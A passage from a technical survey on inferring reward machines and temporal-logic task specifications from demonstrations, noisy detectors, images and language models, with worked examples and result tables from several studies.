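Queries cut the memory by a factor of almost 170 but only halve the time. The solver spent 2,350 of its 2,417 seconds on the initial problem at depth 6, before the first query. With known labels, the earlier program solved the patrol task at the same depth in 0.81 seconds. The two programs ran in different experiments, and the later one had far more solutions to find, but these differences are unlikely to explain a nearly 3,000-fold gap. For this small grid, choosing histories well solves the memory problem, but searching for a labelling is still slow.

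In a second task, which began with even less information, a robot had to alternate between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. At depth 3, more than 150,000 solutions fitted the data, and the program kept 10,000 of them. When it compared 100 candidates at a time, all 15 trials reached the correct answer by depth 12. When it compared 50, they all reached it by depth 18. Random pairs had made no useful progress by depth 20, and the exhaustive method was impractical beyond depth 10.

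### Too few demonstrations

In these grid experiments, the program can look up the demonstrator's exact action probabilities after any history. Recorded runs provide only frequencies, which differ by chance even when the underlying probabilities are equal. Shehab and colleagues therefore accept a distinguishing pair only if their frequencies differ by enough, given the number of observations.

With m actions and n visits to an environment state after a particular history, the probability that the observed action frequencies differ from the true probabilities by more than ε in total is at most (2^m − 2) · e^(−nε²/2). The program sets ε to half the observed difference between the two histories' action frequencies. It accepts the pair if the two error probabilities add up to no more than a chosen limit, which is 5 per cent in the block-stacking experiments below.

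Suppose an agent with four possible moves goes north 50 per cent of the time after one history and 30 per cent of the time after another, and goes south correspondingly more often after the second. The total difference in move probabilities is 0.4, so ε is 0.2, and the program needs 317 visits to the same cell after each history. Since the number of histories grows exponentially with their length, few long histories will have that many visits.

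Some false pairs still pass the test, and a single one can make the SAT problem unsolvable or force an unnecessary machine state. Shehab and colleagues therefore use a MAX-SAT solver, which violates as few of the pairs as possible while still enforcing the rules that make the machine deterministic and complete.

The tests used block stacking, with three coloured blocks and three piles. In the first task, the demonstrator must build three particular configurations in order. The second task, stack-avoid, includes a bad configuration. After building it, the demonstrator can no longer earn a reward and moves blocks at random. All runs had 20 steps.

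| Demonstrations | Stack: pairs | Stack: solutions | Stack-avoid: pairs | Stack-avoid: solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84 | 24 | 130 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1,965 | 4 | 1,680 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,242 | 2 | 4,771 | 4 |

Each machine appears twice, because its two non-initial states can swap names. A million demonstrations therefore identified the first task. After 5,000, only two different machines already remained, and they differed in a single transition. The next 95,000 demonstrations added more than 1,600 pairs without ruling out either machine.

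In stack-avoid, two machines with the same number of states still fit the evidence even after a million demonstrations. In the true machine, building the bad configuration after the first required one leads to a permanent failure state, while in the other it leaves the state unchanged. The other machine therefore does not distinguish a run that has failed from one that can still succeed.

To separate them, an observer would have to compare two histories that end in the first required configuration, only one of which passes through the bad configuration. The demonstrator moves at random after that history but continues with the task after the other. However, the history with the bad configuration occurs only if the demonstrator builds that configuration by mistake and then happens to return to the first required one, and this has to happen often enough to pass the statistical test.

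This matters to anyone who reads the inferred machine as a statement of the demonstrator's goal. The rival machine can still reproduce the demonstrator's caution, because the reward step can attach a penalty to the bad configuration. The two machines then differ only in whether the run is lost after that configuration, as in the true task, or continues after the penalty, as in the rival. Competent demonstrators make few serious mistakes, so their behaviour gives the least evidence about the part of the goal that concerns failure. Listing all the smallest machines exposes this gap, which a program that returns the first machine it finds would hide. Here the list was short enough for Shehab and colleagues to check by hand.

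They also applied the method to recordings of real mice exploring a maze. The animals never visited most of the states, and about 92 per cent of the estimated action probabilities were zero. The reward step needs logarithms, so the researchers raised every probability to at least 0.05. The policy derived from the inferred rewards was at a distance of 2.66 from the mice's estimated policy, compared with 2.97 for random movement. Allowing a third machine state made the fit slightly worse, at 2.71. The method can produce a readable machine from animal behaviour, but this one explains little of what the mice did.

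### Machines that no demonstration can separate

More runs could eventually settle the stack-avoid case, but other ambiguities would remain even with unlimited data and an instant solver. Shehab and colleagues call two reward machines *policy-equivalent* in an environment if their optimal demonstrators act identically after every history that can occur there. Their theorem guarantees a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one, and the program returns one with the fewest states.

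The smallest machine may therefore omit part of the task. For example, it may leave out getting coffee if the only route to the office passes the coffee machine. The demonstrator then behaves the same way whether or not the task requires coffee, so only demonstrations in a building with a route that avoids the coffee machine could reveal the difference.

Demonstrations also can't determine the absolute values of rewards when runs never end, because adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change which behaviour is best.

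Policy equivalence can also make an inference look less certain than it is, because the active method stops only when all remaining candidates are renamings of one another. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* notes that this condition is stricter than necessary, since the method could also stop once all the candidates are policy-equivalent. That would require a test for policy equivalence, which the current version lacks.

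### Formulas from demonstrations

Successful demonstrations alone are also not enough to identify a temporal formula, because the formula "true" fits any set of them. Earlier researchers made up for the lack of negative examples with assumptions about the demonstrator.

One approach uses probability to search a pool of candidate formulas for the one that best explains the demonstrations. A formula gains support if the demonstrator satisfies it much more often than random behaviour would. The formula "true" gains no support because random behaviour always satisfies it too. Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and Sanjit Seshia developed this idea in 2020 with a maximum-entropy model of the demonstrator, similar to the one Shehab and colleagues later used for reward machines.

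Assuming that demonstrators act efficiently can also provide contrast. If a demonstrator takes a detour, the shorter route probably breaks a rule. This inference is less secure when people take needlessly long routes. Also in 2020, Glen Chou, Necmiye Ozay and Dmitry Berenson inferred formulas for tasks with several stages from demonstrations that obey the formula but may be suboptimal.

*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, July 2026) allows for a different fault in the data, namely errors in the recorded labels, such as those from a faulty sensor. Its "demonstrations" are traces marked positive or negative, so the method infers nothing from a demonstrator's choice of actions.

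For each recorded trace, the program considers all traces that differ from it in at most k truth values. A two-step trace over two propositions has five such versions if k is 1, including the original. A ten-step trace over three propositions has 31 versions for k = 1 and 31,931 for k = 4. The program looks for a small formula that gives the right verdict on at least one version of each trace, though the formula is allowed to fail on a limited share of the traces.

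Fahim and colleagues tested the method on six formulas over two propositions. The errors affected one proposition within a window of at most four steps.

| True formula | Size | Inferred formula | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| F p | 2 | p | 0.05 s |
| G ¬p | 3 | ¬p | 7.1 s |
| G(q → G p) | 5 | G(q → p) | 4.3 s |
| F q → (p U q) | 6 | p U q | 30.5 s |
| F q → (¬p U q) | 7 | ¬p U q | 23.5 s |
| G ¬p ∨ F(p ∧ F q) | 9 | (q → p) U p | 5.2 s |

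The method did not recover any of the six exactly. Fahim and colleagues count five as partial recoveries of the temporal relationships, but two of the inferred formulas, p and ¬p, contain no temporal operator and describe only the first moment. The tolerance for errors probably contributes to this, because the program was allowed to misclassify some of the traces and chose a shorter formula over a longer one if it stayed within that limit, which was between 14 and 25 per cent depending on the test.

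They also simulated an air-conditioning system with three propositions, "hot", "occupied" and "AC on". The true rule was that whenever the room is hot and occupied, the AC is on at the next step. In three of four tests, the program returned "whenever the AC is on, the room is occupied", which omits the temperature and reverses the implication. The researchers had required the formula to mention the AC and occupancy but not the temperature. The fourth test returned a nine-node formula that is hard to interpret. The four searches took 6.5 to 73 seconds. An older MAX-SAT method with the same requirement took less than 2.5 seconds each time and returned the same reversed rule in one test. Allowing for errors in the traces thus made the search slower without recovering the rule.

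People can provide evidence that demonstrations lack by judging runs as well as performing them. Roy and Huang give the example of a service robot that must deliver each object before it picks up the next. A careful demonstrator never picks up two objects in a row, so the demonstrations don't show whether doing so is forbidden or merely unusual. Their program constructs the run "pickup, pickup, deliver" and submits it to a simulated user, who rejects it. The program identified the rule after 20 verdicts, or 16 when the user also hinted that a delivery should follow every pickup.

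## Learning task structure from images, sensors and continuous states

A program that infers automata receives only labels, so larger observations need not make its problem harder. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers and a position on the office grid contains two, but if one labelling function produces the same labels from images as another does from coordinates, the inference problem is the same.

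WaterWorld, the simulation with moving coloured balls, supports this argument. The agent observes 52 numbers, which give its position and velocity and the relative positions and velocities of twelve balls. The solver that Parac and colleagues use works with only six propositions, one for each colour the agent can touch. With correct labels, inferring the machine for "touch red, green and blue in order" took an average of 0.05 per cent of total running time, compared with 0.18 per cent for the task of visiting four marked spots on the office grid. Inference from demonstrations is a partial exception, because the history length in Shehab and colleagues' theorem grows with the number of environment states.

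But someone has to choose the propositions, and the system needs a way to detect them. The labels must contain enough information to determine the reward. Without a proposition for coffee, for example, no machine can distinguish a run that fetched coffee from one that didn't. A designer could include every proposition that might matter, but this would make the alphabet much larger. Even a well-chosen proposition is of little use if the detector often gets it wrong.

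### What one wrong label does

Suppose the detector misses the coffee in the only successful run of the coffee sample, so that ∅ c ∅ ∅ o becomes ∅ ∅ ∅ ∅ o. The failed runs ∅ o and ∅ ∅ o do not change. A machine can now separate success from failure only by counting steps, and three states are no longer enough.

To see why, let sᵢ be the state after i empty labels. The label o must lead from s₄ to an accepting state and from s₁ and s₂ to rejecting ones, so s₄ differs from both. The states s₁ and s₂ also differ from each other, since otherwise the machine would stay in that state and s₄ would be the same. If these were the only three states, s₃ would equal s₄, because setting s₃ equal to s₁ or s₂ would make s₄ equal to s₂. The empty label would then lead from s₁ to s₂, from s₂ to s₄ and from s₄ to itself. None of the three states would lead to s₁, but the initial state must, so it is a fourth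 state.

Longer runs make the smallest machine larger. For example, if the agent takes 30 apparently uneventful steps before it reaches the office, and the sample contains enough failed runs of other lengths, the smallest machine has more than 30 states.

Many programs delete empty labels and merge consecutive repeats before the search, which stops machines from counting steps. In this example, this compression turns the successful run and both failed runs into the single label o. That trace is both positive and negative, so no machine of any size fits. A false alarm can cause the same contradiction. If the detector reports coffee at the start of the failed run ∅ o, the trace becomes c o, the same trace that a correctly labelled success gives after compression.

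Such errors are hard to avoid. With eight detectors that are each wrong on 1 per cent of readings, a five-step run has a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one error.

### Learning a machine while acting

The first methods for learning reward machines during reinforcement learning assumed that every label was correct. They started with a simple machine and trained the agent with it. When a run contradicted the machine, for example because the agent completed the task but the machine did not reach its accepting state, they added the run's trace to the sample and inferred a new machine.

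According to Parac and colleagues, the main methods either fix a maximum number of states or add states one at a time. Toro Icarte and colleagues fixed a maximum in 2019 and treated the problem as discrete optimisation. DeepSynth, which Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues published in 2021, also fixes a maximum but uses program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that reproduce given examples. Zhe Xu and colleagues, in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, used a SAT solver and added states one at a time, which yields a smallest machine. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also added states one at a time in their program ISA, but used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples.

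The OfficeWorld and WaterWorld tasks that became standard tests in this field require small machines, with three to six states. ISA solved the WaterWorld task of touching four balls in order, which requires five states. It has also been proven to reach a correct machine after finitely many revisions, provided the labels are right.

### Prob-IRM replaces labels with probabilities

Prob-IRM, which Parac and colleagues published in October 2026, extends ISA to unreliable detectors. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each proposition is true at each step. Suppose a grid of 108 cells has two coffee machines, and the detector is right 99 per cent of the time whether or not there is coffee. When it detects coffee, there is only a 65 per cent chance that the agent is at a coffee machine, because the other 106 cells produce about one false detection for every two correct ones.

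The agent therefore keeps a belief about the machine state. After this report, it assigns a probability of about 65 per cent to "coffee in hand" and 35 per cent to "no coffee". Its policy takes these probabilities as input along with the observation.

To infer the machine, Prob-IRM draws ten possible traces from the probabilities recorded for each run. In the example, six or seven of them would typically include the coffee. It then compresses the traces, counts duplicates, and gives each distinct trace a penalty that grows with its frequency. It also gives extra weight to outcomes that are rare in the data, because an untrained agent fails far more often than it succeeds.

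A solver called ILASP then searches for the machine that minimises the sum of its length and the penalties for the traces it gets wrong. An occasional wrong label now adds a small penalty instead of forcing the solver to add states. But low penalties led to machines too simple to solve the coffee-and-mail task reliably.

Prob-IRM allows up to ten machine states from the start. It can't add them one at a time, as ISA does, because with too few states the solver would return a machine that incurs penalties for the traces it doesn't fit, and the search would stop. The machine Prob-IRM learns has the best score, but it may contradict some traces and is not necessarily the smallest for the task.

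During training, Prob-IRM compares its belief at the end of each run with the actual outcome, which it assumes the agent knows for certain. If the average mismatch exceeds a threshold, it infers a new machine, which replaces the old one only if it scores better. Prob-IRM also generates traces from the current machine so that the sample still includes valid behaviour that a trained agent rarely shows.

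Unlike ISA, Prob-IRM is not guaranteed to converge. Parac and colleagues construct a task in which the agent must visit either A or B, and the penalty for misclassifying half the traces is smaller than the penalty for adding another edge. Prob-IRM then alternates forever between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. This is unlikely to matter in practice, because each switch needs more new traces than the last, and the hundredth needs about 500 million.

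### How Prob-IRM performs with noisy detectors

Parac and colleagues tested detectors with "confidence" levels of 100, 90 and 80 per cent. The noise is lower than these figures make it sound, because confidence here means the probability that a reported event really happened, not the share of readings that are correct. With two coffee machines in 108 cells, a detector must be right on about 99.5 per cent of readings to reach 80 per cent confidence. In the main tests, only the detector for the task's first event was noisy, except in the coffee-and-mail task, where the detectors for the first two events were noisy.

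The table compares Prob-IRM with two other agents. One uses a correct handcrafted machine, and the other replaces the machine with a recurrent neural network, which has memory. The last two columns show the solver's average share of the total running time. The state counts include "done" but not failure.

| Task | States | Prob-IRM against handcrafted machine | Recurrent network | Solver time, 100% confidence | Solver time, 80% confidence |
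|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 3 | equal, but slower to learn | fails | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Coffee and mail | 5 | comparable | fails | 0.02% | 0.31% |
| Four spots in order | 5 | worse at 80% confidence | fails | 0.18% | 27% |
| Three balls in order | 4 | close | learns slowly | 0.05% | 2.4% |
| Red before green, blue at any time | 6 | equal | learns slowly | 1.4% | 0.56% |
| Four balls in order | 5 | solves it at every level | fails | 3.9% | 5.8% |

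ISA did well on most tasks with perfect detectors but much worse with noisy ones. It failed on the four-ball task even without noise. Parac and colleagues attribute this to their training setup, which adds many contradicting traces at once and makes the solver time out.

Noise can also make the search take much longer. For four spots in order, noise raised the solver's average share of the running time from 0.18 per cent to 27 per cent, and to 75 per cent in the worst run, although the number of machine states stayed the same.

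In a separate test at 80 per cent confidence, Parac and colleagues varied the number of spots. The agents did well with up to three, started to struggle with four and mostly failed with five. They attribute the failures to the chance of recording a successful run without errors, which falls exponentially with the length of the task. The cap on machine size does not explain the failures, because a machine for five spots has six states and the limit was ten.

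Better inference cannot make up for every bad detector. When Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated detectors with simple trained classifiers, Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the handcrafted machine on the coffee task, but both fell short of the best possible performance. The weakest classifier had an average F1 score of 0.59 out of 1, a measure that accounts for both missed events and false alarms.

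Another weakness appears when the detector repeats an error in the same place. If the agent stands still for two more steps and the detector keeps reporting coffee, the belief that it has coffee rises from 65 to 96 per cent, even though the detector may be repeating one mistake. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect in their tests. A camera that consistently mistakes a teapot for a coffee machine would be a harder case, because all its errors would support the same false belief.

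### Training labels and machines by gradient descent

A different approach is to learn the labelling function from the rewards. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, assume that the machine is known and train a neural network to recognise its symbols in raw observations. For each symbol j, they write the machine's transitions as a table Tⱼ. If the network assigns probability pⱼ to symbol j, and q is the current belief about the machine state, the next belief is

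q′ = Σⱼ pⱼ · (q Tⱼ).

Suppose the automaton starts in "no coffee" and the network gives an image a 0.65 probability of showing the coffee machine. The estimated probability of "coffee in hand" is then 0.65. If the agent later reaches the office, the predicted reward is also 0.65. If the actual reward is 1, the program can work backwards through the multiplications and adjust the network to give the coffee image a higher score, without anyone having to label the image. *DeepDFA* (2026) also assumes that the automaton is known and only the perception is missing.

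In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) train the transition tables along with the network. The tables contain probabilities, which a temperature setting can push towards 0 and 1 so that the machine becomes nearly deterministic. For five symbols and 30 states, the tables contain 4,500 adjustable numbers. There are about 10^221 possible transition tables of that size for an exact search, which would also have to find the unknown labels. The experiments in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* show that exact search for both the table and the labels can be slow even on a 16-cell grid.

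In the tasks, an agent had to visit items in a given order or in any order, and sometimes avoid others. The agents generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, and did about equally well with 64-by-64 images and with coordinates. This supports the view that high-dimensional observations are not an obstacle in themselves. However, the images showed a simple grid, and Dewidar and Umili gave the program the correct number of symbols, five.

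Gradient descent does not guarantee that the machine fits the observed rewards, or that it is the smallest one that does. Agents with 30 available states earned almost the same rewards as agents with five, so the 30-state result is not evidence that the method can recover a 30-state task. The evaluation measured how much reward the agents earned, which does not show whether the machine matches the intended rule. The learned symbols also have no names, so a person would have to look at the images behind each one to interpret the machine.

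In *Time to Reason*, Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026) train a network, without using an automaton, to recognise what images show. The LTLf formula is known, and each training sequence of images is labelled only as satisfying or violating it. Truth values range from 0 to 1. In one version, "and" takes the smaller of its two operands' values, and F ("eventually") takes the largest value its operand has from the current position onwards.

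For the coffee formula, F(c ∧ F o), suppose the network's scores for c are 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and its highest score for o is 0.9, at the last position. Then F o is 0.9 at every position, and c ∧ F o is highest at the second position, where it is 0.8, so the whole formula has the value 0.8. If the sequence is marked as satisfying the formula, training raises the coffee score at the second position, because that score limits the result.

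Evaluating a formula this way takes one pass through its syntax tree and doesn't require building an automaton first. Andreoni and colleagues tested combinations of common temporal patterns on three parallel streams of digit or clothing images. Their method was about as accurate as a leading automaton-based one, and its training scaled much better. However, its intermediate truth values only approximate the logic, and it doesn't search for the formula.

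### Machines written by language models

A language model can propose a machine directly from a description of the task. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o receives a written task and a picture of the environment. It then writes the machine, a description of each machine state, and Python code for the labelling function. A second model criticises the draft, and a person can step in.

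The most complex environment was a three-dimensional world similar to Minecraft, where the agent had to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, but was rewarded only for the diamond. The agent made almost no progress without the machine but consistently completed all four stages with it. The approach also helped simulated robot arms, whose observations consist of 39 numbers.

No one had to correct the machine for the diamond task, but people had to help with other tasks. In one, the model did not account for the agent dropping a key after picking it up. In the robot tasks, the rewards encouraged the arm to grasp an object and then leave it where it was, so a person rescaled the rewards.

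Such a machine is not guaranteed to fit any recorded behaviour. Creus Castanyer and colleagues instead guarantee that the intermediate rewards do not change which policy is best, provided that the agent cannot gain reward by repeating a cycle and that the final reward exceeds everything it can collect without finishing. For example, if picking up a key adds 0.1 and losing it subtracts 0.1, repeating the two earns nothing. These conditions keep the agent from exploiting the intermediate rewards, but they cannot show that the model represented the task correctly.

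In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) point out that this system's labelling code relies on the environment's source code. A robot in a real kitchen does not have that code. Their own system, from November 2026, therefore detects the propositions with Gemma-4-31B, a vision-language model that can answer questions about images. The same model also writes the machine. In 114 of 120 attempts, its machine was equivalent to one that experts had written, and the other six machines were malformed.

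However, Parac and Ardon used the expert-written machines to train the agents, so their success rates do not measure the whole process from description to behaviour. In the most demanding task, the agent must visit two red objects, then two blue, then two green. Tracking progress takes ten machine states, more than any of the machines in the main Prob-IRM tests. The agents succeeded in 98 per cent of runs on a simple grid and 74 per cent in a three-dimensional environment. Correct labels gave almost the same results, so the failures in three dimensions came from learning to act rather than from detecting objects.

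The agents also needed the machine. When the vision-language model instead judged progress on the whole task from images, agents on the grid almost never completed the six-object task. A single image does not show which objects the agent has already visited.

Labels were less reliable in a simulated robot scene with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube. The table shows success rates there when the system accepted every label, tracked a belief about the machine state, or received the correct labels.

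| Task | Labels accepted as correct | Belief about the state | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 53% | 73% | 72% |

The belief uses knowledge about which events are possible, for instance that the robot can't open a locked drawer. It made up for nearly all the labelling errors in three of the four tasks, but failed in the second task because the model often didn't recognise a closed drawer or window. The method also needs an estimate of how often the model gets each proposition wrong, which Parac and Ardon obtained from a small set of runs with correct labels.

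Language models thus reduce the work of choosing propositions. In every test run, the model listed all the propositions the tasks required, but it could do so because the tasks were described to it in writing. These systems translate a stated goal into a machine, whereas inference from behaviour is for when nobody has stated the goal or the statement may be incomplete.

The comparison by Creus Castanyer and colleagues includes L*LM, a 2025 method by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues that combines expert demonstrations with a language model, which answers the membership queries of Angluin's L* algorithm. The language model could serve as the teacher that recorded behaviour lacks, but a wrong answer about a single trace can add a false state to the machine, just as a wrong label can.
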